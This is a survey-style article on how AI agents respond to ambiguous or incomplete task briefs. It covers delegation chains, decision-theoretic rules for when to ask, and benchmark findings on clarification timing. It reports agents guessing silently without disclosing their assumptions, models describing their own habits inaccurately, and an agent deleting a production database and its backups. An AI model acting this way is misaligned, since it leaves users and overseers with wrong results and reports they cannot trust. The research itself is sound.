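# Asking or guessing: how AI agents handle ambiguous task briefs, alone and in delegation chains

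## What an ambiguous brief is and how an agent can respond to it

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, with a large language model choosing each step. The model reads the task, proposes an action such as a web search or a command, reads the result, and continues until it treats the work as finished. People now give such agents jobs like repairing software, compiling reports and booking travel, and their descriptions of these jobs often leave something open. The agent can ask about the gap or fill it itself, with or without telling anyone.

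### Agents, briefs and delegation chains

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, which plans, and software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back. It calls the part that runs this loop the harness, and the added tools and memory the scaffold. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler division, in which the harness assembles what the model reads and manages its use of tools. The simpler sense is enough here because, for asking and guessing, it only matters whether the surrounding software gives the model the facts it needs and a way to ask somebody a question.

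The brief is the text and context that an agent receives as its task. A brief from a person is typically a typed request plus any files and earlier conversation that the software running the agent adds. A brief from another agent can contain much less. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on its Claude models, one agent can start a subagent, a second agent that takes over part of the work. The subagent normally starts with none of the earlier conversation. The first agent passes it a single piece of text, and the subagent starts without any file path or decision missing from that text.

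Handing work on in this way creates a delegation chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) takes the idea from contract law, where delegation transfers a duty from one party to another. In its account, a human delegates to an agent, which may pass part of its authority to another agent. Each handover is a hop, and the whole task should serve the original human's wishes. An agent that divides up work and briefs others is an orchestrator. Upstream means nearer to the original human, and downstream means further away.

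*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes clarity of intent in its definition of good delegation, but ordinary users have trouble making their intent clear. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a user study, one participant asked for a slide deck about bats and got a stream of bat pictures with little text. Users found it demanding to recall and spell out everything an agent needs.

In a hypothetical case lightly adapted from Reid and colleagues, an employee asks the company's chatbot assistant to book a flight to Sydney next week for a conference, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The assistant looks up the dates and the address, then sends a brief in plain prose to a second agent that makes the bookings. The brief repeats the request accurately but gives no departure airport or cabin class, because the employee mentioned neither. The booking agent assumes that the traveller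 is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually true of the people it books for, and buys a business-class ticket from the head-office airport. Both assumptions are wrong this time. The case has the parts of a real chain, with an original human, two hops, and a guess made at the far end by the agent that knew least about the traveller.

### What makes a brief underspecified

A brief is underspecified when, together with all the available context, it does not settle what the agent should do. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, separate ambiguity, which is a property of wording, from underspecification, which depends on what else the agent can see. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. That could mean paying it, rejecting it or reporting it, and an agent that simply pays has chosen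 one reading arbitrarily. The same word would be clear enough if the agent could also see a standing rule that covers such requests. Likewise, the Sydney brief is enough to settle the airport for a booking agent that can read the employee's home city in the staff records.

An ambiguous brief allows several readings, while a brief with missing information omits a fact that the task needs. Huang and colleagues built both kinds from the same task, in which an agent had to count the lines of a file. In the ambiguous version, the user wants a "suitable summary" of the file. In the other, the user identifies the file but doesn't say what to produce. *HiddenLens* (2026), which deals with software requirements, defines missing information as everything a competent engineer would have to assume to carry out a requirement correctly, minus what the requirement states. An ambiguous point is stated, but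 people can read it in conflicting ways. In the Sydney request, "near the venue" is ambiguous and the departure airport is missing.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "underspecification" only for missing information, while Huang and colleagues use it for both forms. The broader usage is more convenient for agents, since they face the same choice of what to do next either way.

Pu and colleagues also sorted gaps by subject. They went through 33 simulated office tasks, looked at which absent details made agents fail or diverge, and arrived at four kinds:

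| What is unclear | What the agent does not know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary." For whom, and how long? |
| Input | Which file, source or system to use | "Use the latest dataset." Stored where? |
| Constraint | The limits and rules that apply | "Book a reasonable flight." On what budget? |
| Background context | The people, jargon and unwritten rules involved | "Send the report to the team." Which team? |

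These categories can overlap. In the Sydney case, the cabin class is a missing constraint, but the departure airport could count as either an input or background. Huang and colleagues treat inputs as part of context and use three categories. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a study of agents that maintain live computer systems, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether the instruction settles the operation, the object and the permitted scope.

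### The possible responses

An agent facing a gap has six broad options.

| Response | What the booking agent does | What reaches the people upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Sends a question about airport and cabin before booking | The question |
| Look the fact up | Reads the home city in staff records and the cabin in the travel policy | A booking that rests on evidence |
| State an assumption and proceed | Books, and reports which airport and cabin it assumed | The booking and the assumption |
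| Guess silently | Books the same flight and reports success | The booking alone |
| Stop without asking | Returns a draft itinerary, with no booking and no question | An unfinished task |
| Refuse | Declines to book | A refusal |

Huang and colleagues define asking, or clarification, as an explicit request to the user or controller for information or permission that the task needs, so an agent that double-checks its own work does not count as asking. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) also find mixed cases in *AgentHabit*, such as an agent that delivers a provisional answer along with its question. They classify each run by the agent's first response to the first missing fact that could change the result. Ji and colleagues split the runs in which an agent does nothing into asking, refusing and deferring, where deferring covers plans and dry runs that end without a clear question. Agents refused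 outright in at most 2.5% of runs in any of the five combinations of model and harness they tested. An agent that stops therefore nearly always either asks or defers, and deferring leaves the person upstream with neither a result nor a question to answer.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for choosing among the responses. Every request rests on claims, for example that only one customer has the name the user gave. Under the standard, an agent may act when one of three conditions is met for each claim: the agent's own observations show that the claim holds, the user has answered a question about it, or the agent has disclosed its doubt while the user can still undo the action. If a harmless lookup can settle a claim, the agent should do that first.

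However, Zhao and colleagues give a short proof that lookups can't always reveal ambiguity. Suppose a search returns only the first match for a name. A database with one matching customer and a database with two can then look identical to the agent, and if they do, any agent will act without asking equally often in both cases. Even a more careful model can't tell the two cases apart without asking a question or using a better search tool.

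Their third condition also applies to a stated assumption. A note in the booking agent's private log does not meet it, because nobody upstream reads the log, and a note that arrives after the free cancellation period is too late. Agents do not reliably meet the condition even when doing so is easy. In a small test with reversible actions and older models, 12 agents acted even though the search had indicated a second match, and 11 of them told the user in at most half of those runs.

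### Why a silent guess is hard to see afterwards

Like any flight confirmation, the one the employee receives shows an airport and a cabin class. It does not show which details the employee chose and which the booking agent supplied. Rereading the brief does not help much either, because nothing in the wording signals a missing assumption, as *HiddenLens* points out for software requirements.

When Huang and colleagues removed only the constraints from a task brief, or made them vague, the completion rate fell by just 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the original constraints fell by 73 points. Checking only for completion would have shown almost no change.

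A person could read the record of the agent's steps instead. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), running three studies of twelve people each with an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts still ended in a wrong answer. For the last study, the researchers built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The samples are small, but the result also casts doubt on stating assumptions, because a listed assumption helps only a reader who recognises that it is false.

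Other models can check an agent's work for guesses, with mixed success. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) deleted requirements from complete software documents, left the finished code unchanged, and had eight models look for behaviour in the code that the shortened documents no longer specified. Given the raw material, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Organising the evidence into a graph beforehand raised the best score to 0.56.

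Users also can't learn an agent's habits just by asking it. Song and colleagues gave 14 models a multiple-choice questionnaire about their typical behaviour. In 62.1% of the answers about missing information, the models chose to proceed and flag their assumptions, but they did so in 35.5% of actual tasks where something was missing.

People tend to discover an agent's guess through its consequences. Song and colleagues describe a traveller without a car who books rooms around an itinerary and only then discovers that the plan depends on driving. Ji and colleagues cite a more damaging case from 2026, in which an agent reportedly working on a test environment at PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups. The agent's instruction had not enforced the limit to the test environment.

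One countermeasure is to make agents write down their choices in advance. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, must record its interpretation of a problem as numbered assumptions before it derives anything, and later steps refer back to the assumptions they rely on. This exposes only the choices that the system recognises as choices. A booking agent that took business class for granted, for example, would not record it as an assumption.

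### How researchers test asking and guessing

Research on clarifying questions is older than agents. In 2020, the ClariQ project studied them in open-ended dialogue, and AmbigQA collected questions with more than one valid answer. CLAMBER (2024) tested whether language models could spot an ambiguous query and write a clarifying question about it. In later work on tools, ToolEmu (2024) examined the risks of giving incomplete instructions to models that can act, and Noisy-ToolBench tested whether models ask when a tool instruction is unclear. Most of this work attached almost no penalty to asking, so it left open when an agent should interrupt a busy person with a question.

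Newer experiments begin with a complete task that agents can already do, at least in good part, and take something away. In the procedure of Pu and colleagues, a language model first splits the brief into removable pieces and gives each two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality estimates whether the task fails without the piece, and guessability whether an agent could infer it. The priority for removal is

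criticality × (1 − guessability).

In the Sydney case, the conference dates might score 1 for both criticality and guessability, since the task depends on them but anyone can find them online. That gives them a priority of 0. A departure airport with criticality 1 and guessability 0.5 would get 0.5. The experimenters then delete the chosen piece or replace it with vague words, and run agents on the result several times. If every run fails, the gap is outcome-critical. If some runs succeed and the end states differ, it is divergent. If all runs reach the same successful end, it is benign, because agents reliably fill it in. A last check removes briefs that have become a different but valid task, as when "users between 18 and 34" becomes "all users". Of 233 shortened office briefs, 146 had outcome-critical gaps, 54 had divergent gaps, 15 had benign gaps, and 18 had become new tasks.

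Huang and colleagues made six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks and scored every run against the original, full specification, including requirements the agent never saw. A run succeeds only if it completes the work and complies with the constraints. This score measures whether the outcome matches what the original human wanted, but not whether the agent behaved reasonably given the information it had, so a sensible but wrong guess fails just as a careless one does. Ji and colleagues isolate the effect of wording even more strictly. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks while keeping the computer environment and the correct action the same.

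A simulated user, a second language model that plays the human, usually answers the agent's questions. Pu and colleagues give theirs the original task and the removed pieces. It answers questions about those pieces and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment. They report pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three attempts, with and without access to this user. Song and colleagues try to make their simulated users more realistic by modeling their writing style and feedback on records of real conversations, because agents behave differently when users withhold information or grow impatient.

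Huang and colleagues do without a simulated user. Questions in their experiment get no reply, and they estimate afterwards what a reply could have been worth:

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Here C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it did not, and F is the average success rate of the same model and harness on the complete brief. A run in which the agent asked is therefore scored F, an estimate of how it would have done with full information. This favors asking, because it assumes that one question recovers everything the experimenters removed from the brief.

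All these experiments pair one agent with one user, real or simulated, so their findings about asking and guessing extend to delegation chains only by inference. A simulated user is easier to ask than a delegator in a chain, because it has the missing fact and replies at once. In the Sydney case, the assistant does not know the departure airport either and would have to ask the employee.

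## When a question is worth its cost, and how fast its value falls

Whether an agent should ask depends on how likely its guess is to be wrong, how much damage a wrong guess would do, and how much trouble the question causes. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, combines these quantities in a short inequality. But the inequality treats asking as a single decision, while an agent's run can last dozens of steps, and an answer that arrives late may be much less useful than the same answer at the start.

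### The basic rule

Suppose an agent's best guess is right with probability p. A right guess costs nothing and a wrong guess costs L, so guessing costs (1 − p)L on average. Asking costs a fixed amount q, which covers the user's time and any delay. If the answer is always correct, asking is cheaper whenever

q < (1 − p)L.

In the Sydney case, the booking agent has to pick a departure airport. Suppose head office is the right choice for 70% of travellers, changing a wrong ticket costs $200, and a question takes $10 of the employee's time. Guessing costs 0.3 × $200 = $60 on average, and asking costs $10. The agent should ask, even though the answer will confirm its guess in seven bookings out of ten.

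Equivalently, the agent should ask when p < 1 − q/L. Here the threshold is 1 − 10/200 = 0.95, so the agent should guess only if it is at least 95% sure. The threshold rises with the cost of a wrong guess. If a wrong ticket cost only $20 to change, the threshold would be 0.5, and an agent that was 70% sure should book without asking.

Chow's rule, published in 1970, is the same rule applied to classification. If a program can decline to label an item at cost c, and an error costs 1, it should give a label only if its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program only needs to know whether this probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the program should give a label at either 0.88 or 0.96. The booking agent likewise only needs to know whether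 its probability of being right is above 0.95.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, an early assistant program from Microsoft Research that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes (the system acts or does not, and the user wanted it to or did not) and derived the probability above which acting is better than doing nothing. Depending on its estimate, LookOut waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Current agents could also offer a partial result, which is sometimes less trouble for the user than either a question or a full guess.

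### Value of information

The inequality reflects a more general idea, the value of information, which Ronald Howard set out in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. In Howard's example, a construction company is bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, and it can learn the lowest competing bid in advance. To value this information, the company calculates its best bid and the resulting profit for every value the competing bid might take, then averages those profits, weighted by how likely each value is. The most it should pay is that average minus the profit it would expect from its best bid without the information. If the company would submit the same bid whatever it learned, the information is worth nothing, however uncertain it was beforehand.

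Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this into a procedure for language-model agents:

VoI(question) = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and proposes a few multiple-choice questions. For each possible answer, it updates the probabilities and picks the best action under them. The average value of the best action across the answers is the first term of the formula. The agent subtracts the cost of asking from each question's value and asks the user the question with the highest result, or acts without asking if no result is positive. For the booking agent, the best action now is worth −$60 and the best action after an answer is worth $0, so the question is worth $60, or $50 after subtracting the $10 cost of asking.

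Dong and colleagues compared this procedure with simpler ones, including a rule that keeps asking until the model's stated confidence passes a fixed threshold. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost. A fixed threshold does badly when the stakes vary. In these tests, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, so the same level of doubt justified more questions about the patient.

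An agent that has decided to ask must also choose what to ask. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, ranked possible questions by their expected value of perfect information:

EVPI(question) = sum over possible answers of [probability of the answer × usefulness of the post with that answer added]

The "post" here is a request for help on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. In the paper's example, somebody needs help with a setting on a computer running the Ubuntu operating system. Asking which version of Ubuntu they have is useful, because they can probably answer and the answer affects the advice. Asking about the make of the wifi card isn't useful, because it makes no difference to the problem. Asking whether they run one particular build of the system is too narrow, since a "no" reveals almost nothing. Unlike Howard's calculation, the formula doesn't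 subtract the value of the original post. This doesn't affect the ranking, because that value is the same for every question about the post, but it means the score alone can't determine whether to ask at all.

Rao and Daumé trained their model on about 77,000 posts, each with a question and an answer, and it beat the simpler models they compared it with. Ten technical experts, working in pairs, also chose the best question for each of 500 posts. The two experts in a pair seldom chose the same one, with an agreement score of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.87 when they counted as agreeing if one expert's favourite was acceptable to the other. Most posts, then, had several good questions, and finding the best one may not matter much.

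Some researchers instead choose the question with the highest information gain, meaning the one whose answer should reduce uncertainty the most. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for questions whose answers raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal. Adding this model to existing agents improved their success rate by 3.7% on average and lengthened runs by only 0.3 steps. However, information gain doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do, so a question can score highly even when its answer hardly affects the result.

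Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared uncertainty reduction with value of information. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the model, two versions of their system designed only to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as the value-of-information version, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, where an agent had to cook according to preferences it did not know, the value-of-information version satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences, about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked. Longer reasoning alone did not produce similar behaviour. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was above the low setting, and the extra reasoning seemed to go into composing an answer.

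### Corrections, wrong answers and misjudged confidence

The basic rule assumes that a wrong guess always causes the full loss L. If the user can easily correct the agent afterwards, the expected loss is smaller and a question is worth less. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for this by treating a correction as another way for the agent to learn what the user wants. When they allowed simulated users to correct a first answer, their system relied on corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods.

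In the Sydney example, suppose the booking agent reports its assumptions, the employee catches a wrong airport nine times out of ten while cancellation is still free, and a correction costs $10. A wrong guess now costs 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $200 = $29 on average. Guessing therefore costs 0.3 × $29 = $8.70, slightly less than asking. If the employee catches only half of the errors, guessing costs $31.50 and the agent should ask. Whether the agent should state an assumption and proceed thus depends on how often people notice false assumptions, and participants in the oversight studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often missed them.

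Answers can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that adapt to individual users, models an answer that is incorrect with a fixed probability. If that probability is e, asking costs q + eL, and the rule becomes

q + eL < (1 − p)L.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly states that an agent should hand a decision to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query. An employee asked about the departure airport will nearly always be right. In a chain, however, the booking agent may be able to ask only the assistant that briefed it. If the assistant has no better information and also guesses head office, its answer is wrong 30% of the time. Asking then has an expected cost of $10 + 0.3 × $200 = $70, compared with $60 for guessing. The formula therefore suggests that a question is only worth sending to somebody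 who knows more than the agent does, though neither work tested this in a chain.

The main practical difficulty is that the agent has to estimate p, which is hard to do from a model's own uncertainty. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) recounts Fumera and colleagues' finding that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities contain significant errors. Overconfidence and underconfidence also have very different costs. A booking agent that is 97% sure but right only 70% of the time will guess, and will lose an average of $50 per booking compared with asking. An underconfident agent wastes at most the $10 that a needless question costs. When L is much larger than q, it is therefore safer for an agent to underestimate its own accuracy, at least until it asks so often that people stop reading its questions.

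### Harm that nobody can undo

Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a database, can't be repaired at any realistic cost. The rule still works in principle if L is very large. With L at $1 million and q at $10, the agent should ask unless it is 99.999% sure. But an agent would have to estimate p extremely accurately to use such a threshold. Small risks also add up. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one.

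*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models this problem mathematically. An agent meets a long series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through the whole series safely. It never observes the probabilities, so it learns only by asking.

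Their first theorem shows that if the share of situations in which the agent asks shrinks towards zero, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. The only general protection is to keep asking at a steady rate.

The agent can gradually stop asking if two further conditions hold. Advice about one situation must carry over to similar ones, and the mentor's way of deciding must be simple enough to learn from examples. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose rate of questions and extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero over time. A booking agent that handles the same kinds of trips every week might meet these conditions, but an agent that receives a new type of task every day probably does not. The result also depends on a mentor who answers whenever the agent asks, which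 an agent running overnight can't count on.

### Interruptions and waiting

The inequality holds q constant, but the cost of a question depends on how busy the person is and what the agent can do while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) splits this cost into the notification, the person's time spent answering, and the delay. In the paper's model, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. An agent can also search existing records for the missing fact, or continue with work that does not depend on it.

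An agent with nothing else to do should search until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then ask. In one worked example, the person it would ask is available half the time, and the records have a 60% chance of containing the fact. Each period of delay adds a loss of 1, the person's time for an answer adds 1, and each search adds 0.1. If a notification adds 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. If it adds 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it adds 8, after three.

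An agent that still has other work to do should sometimes ask earlier than an idle one. It can do that work while it waits for an answer, so it loses little time, whereas searching would take time away from the work. In one numerical example, adding a single unit of other work changes the best first move from searching to asking. The chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, yet the total cost is still as low as possible, so an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily worse.

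When several agents put questions to one person, no priority score calculated separately for each task can always put the questions in the right order. Wang and colleagues show this with an example. Task A is urgent, and its missing fact is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its missing fact is probably not in the records. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first, for a total cost of 6.10 rather than 6.14. If there is also a task C that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, for a total cost of 7.36 rather than 7.65, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. An agent that compares q with (1 − p)L on its own can't account for this, because the true q depends on other agents' questions, which it doesn't see.

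Wang and colleagues also propose a scheduling method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average and cut costs by 18 to 31% compared with common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that answers are always correct and that the chance of a search succeeding is known. All the agents work in parallel for the same person, so the model covers competition for that person's attention but not the relaying of questions through other agents.

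### How the value of an answer falls during a run

An agent may notice a gap, or receive an answer, when it has already done half of the work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a study from the professional services firm PwC, measured how much this delay matters. Their starting point is an upper limit on the value of an answer at time t:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

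VOI(0) is the answer's value at the start, and C(t) is the share of the work already committed, meaning work that depended on the missing fact and can't be undone. If the answer to the booking agent's question was worth $60 at the start and 40% of the work is committed, it is now worth at most $36. Once C(t) passes five sixths, the answer is worth less than the $10 it costs to ask.

The bound is more a way of thinking about delay than a measured law. Gulati and colleagues define C as the fraction of the actions so far that depend on the missing fact. Taken literally, this would make C equal to 1 after a single such action and the answer worthless, so it makes more sense to read C as a share of the whole job. Agents can also undo much real work, such as edits to a file. Gulati and colleagues did not measure C directly in the experiment. They used the bound to predict that a missing goal would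 cause harm early, because nearly every later step depends on it, and that a missing input would matter more gradually.

To test this, the team took 84 incomplete briefs from Pu and colleagues' collection and supplied the missing fact partway through each run in a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask for it. The message came after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the same model had needed with the full brief. For comparison, agents also worked with the full brief, and with the incomplete brief and no clarification. With three attempts per condition, there were more than 6,000 runs.

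The briefs came from three task sets: MCP-Atlas (short jobs using software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real programs). The table gives pass@3 scores, and its last column gives the number of task-model combinations behind each row.

| Tasks and missing fact | Full brief | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No clarification | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
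| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 18 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 28 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 24 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 31 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 65 |
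| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 50 |

The result is clearest for missing goals on MCP-Atlas, where supplying the goal at 10% of the run raised the score to 0.78, close to the 0.80 that agents reached with the full brief. Supplying it at 30% gave only a quarter of the possible gain, and at 70% it gave none. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data as CSV for use in a spreadsheet, but agents that weren't told this chose JSON, a format meant for programs. When the request for CSV came halfway through, two of three models had to throw away three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

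When inputs are missing on MCP-Atlas, the score falls more gradually as clarification comes later, from 0.46 at 10% to 0.25 at 90%, which is below the 0.33 that agents scored with no clarification. Gulati and colleagues attribute the slower decline to exploration, since an agent that doesn't know which database table to use can list the tables and often find the right one. They conclude that input information stays useful until about halfway, which is generous, because at 30% and 50% the score was only 0.03 above the no-clarification level, about an eighth of the gap between no clarification and the full brief.

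MCP-Atlas provides no evidence about when to clarify constraints, because agents scored 0.12 with or without them. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents given the constraint 10% of the way through the task scored 0.81, the same as with the full brief. At 90%, they scored 0.68, still well above the 0.56 for no clarification. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that clarification of any type after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. Agents given goals or inputs late on SWE-Bench Pro also did better than those given no clarification. This is probably because an agent can rewrite its code, whereas in a short tool-use task it may already have delivered its result.

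But some of the flatness on SWE-Bench Pro comes from the method. A few of its tasks needed only one action with the full brief, and for those all five messages arrived after the first action. Late messages can also do harm. In an office task, agents learned halfway through that all figures in a budget report had to be in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors when they converted their numbers.

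The samples are too small for fine distinctions. With 28 combinations, the drop below the no-clarification level for late inputs is about two tasks. The advantage of late constraints on SWE-Bench Pro is about four out of 31. Several scores on that benchmark are higher than with the full brief, which the team attributes mainly to chance. In a stricter statistical test, a message during the run reliably helped only when it supplied a missing goal or constraint no later than the 30% point, in tasks where agents always failed without that fact.

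It is also unclear how well the results generalize across models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash ran on all three sets of tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 ran only on MCP-Atlas. Gulati and colleagues compared which tasks each model solved under each timing, using a correlation where 1 means identical rankings. Correlations were 0.78 to 0.87 among the three models on TheAgentCompany, but 0.34 to 0.67 among all four models across all the tasks. Timing made the least difference on TheAgentCompany, so the higher correlations there may mostly reflect which tasks were hard for every model.

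Late answers also waste work, even when the task eventually succeeds. On TheAgentCompany, the share of actions taken before the answer that did not appear in runs with the full brief rose from zero when the answer came 10% of the way through the run to 21.7% when it came 90% of the way through. On SWE-Bench Pro, the number of such actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4 per run. These figures are upper limits on the wasted work, because some of the extra actions were exploration that helped the agent later.

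### When models could ask for themselves

In a separate part of the study, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether and when to ask. Each model ran 100 sessions on incomplete briefs from TheAgentCompany and had a tool to question a simulated user who knew the missing fact.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Successful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
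| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not stated |

The prompt warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to use the tool to get it. Even so, Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, it asked exactly one question, while GPT-5.2 often asked more than one. GPT-5.2 still succeeded less often, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to its questions.

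Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. For goals, that conclusion rests on comparing when the models asked on one set of tasks with a steep early drop in value that appeared mainly on another, MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, even a goal supplied at 10% of the run did not help. The sessions do show that the models tended to start working first and ask near the middle, if at all. Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages describe an earlier generation.

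All these runs involved a single agent. If the same pattern holds in a delegation chain, a subagent starts at a disadvantage, because the agents above it have already used up part of the run by the time it receives its brief. A booking agent that asks about the purpose of the trip in its first step may still be asking late in the employee's task.

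## How agents notice that information is missing

An agent can weigh asking against guessing only if it has noticed that information is missing. In the Sydney case, the booking agent never compares $10 with $60 if it reads the brief, thinks of the head-office airport and starts searching for flights. Some agents notice a gap and still act without asking.

Gaps in a request are hard for a language model to notice because it produces only one continuation of the text. A likely continuation is a competent response to the most common reading, and nothing forces the model to list the other readings. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026), a test of coding agents, gives an example in which the user wants to "organize" a list of records. CodeLlama-70B, an older model, immediately offered code to sort the records by ID in ascending order. The user had specified neither the ID nor the order, but the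 reply reads as if they had. GPT-5 Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting, and in which direction.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the task

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, distinguishes specification uncertainty, where an agent is unsure what the user wants, from model uncertainty, where it is unsure how to achieve it. Only specification uncertainty is a reason to ask the user what they meant.

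A single confidence score mixes uncertainty about the request with uncertainty about the action. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, gives the example of "find me a shirt", with no colour or size. An agent might report low confidence, but it might also do so with a full description if the shop sold dozens of similar shirts. Or it might pick an arbitrary shirt and report high confidence because buying it is easy. Similarly, the booking agent knows how to buy a ticket from head office, so its confidence in each step doesn't indicate that the airport is missing from the request.

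### Telling vague software issues from complete ones

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) tested whether coding agents notice when a task description is missing a lot of information. GPT-4o summarised the 500 real software issues in SWE-Bench Verified, which human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. The summaries kept the technical terms but dropped the details needed for a solution, such as error messages and code snippets. On average, they kept about 18% of the original words. Issues that real users had left vague usually contained more concrete detail than these summaries, so the gaps should have been comparatively easy to spot.

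Each agent randomly received either the complete issue or the summary, and could ask questions. The researchers tried three instructions. The neutral one told the agent to ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check carefully for gaps before starting, and the strong one told it that its success depended on having every relevant detail. The table shows how often each model asked questions about vague issues and, after the slash, about complete ones.

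| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

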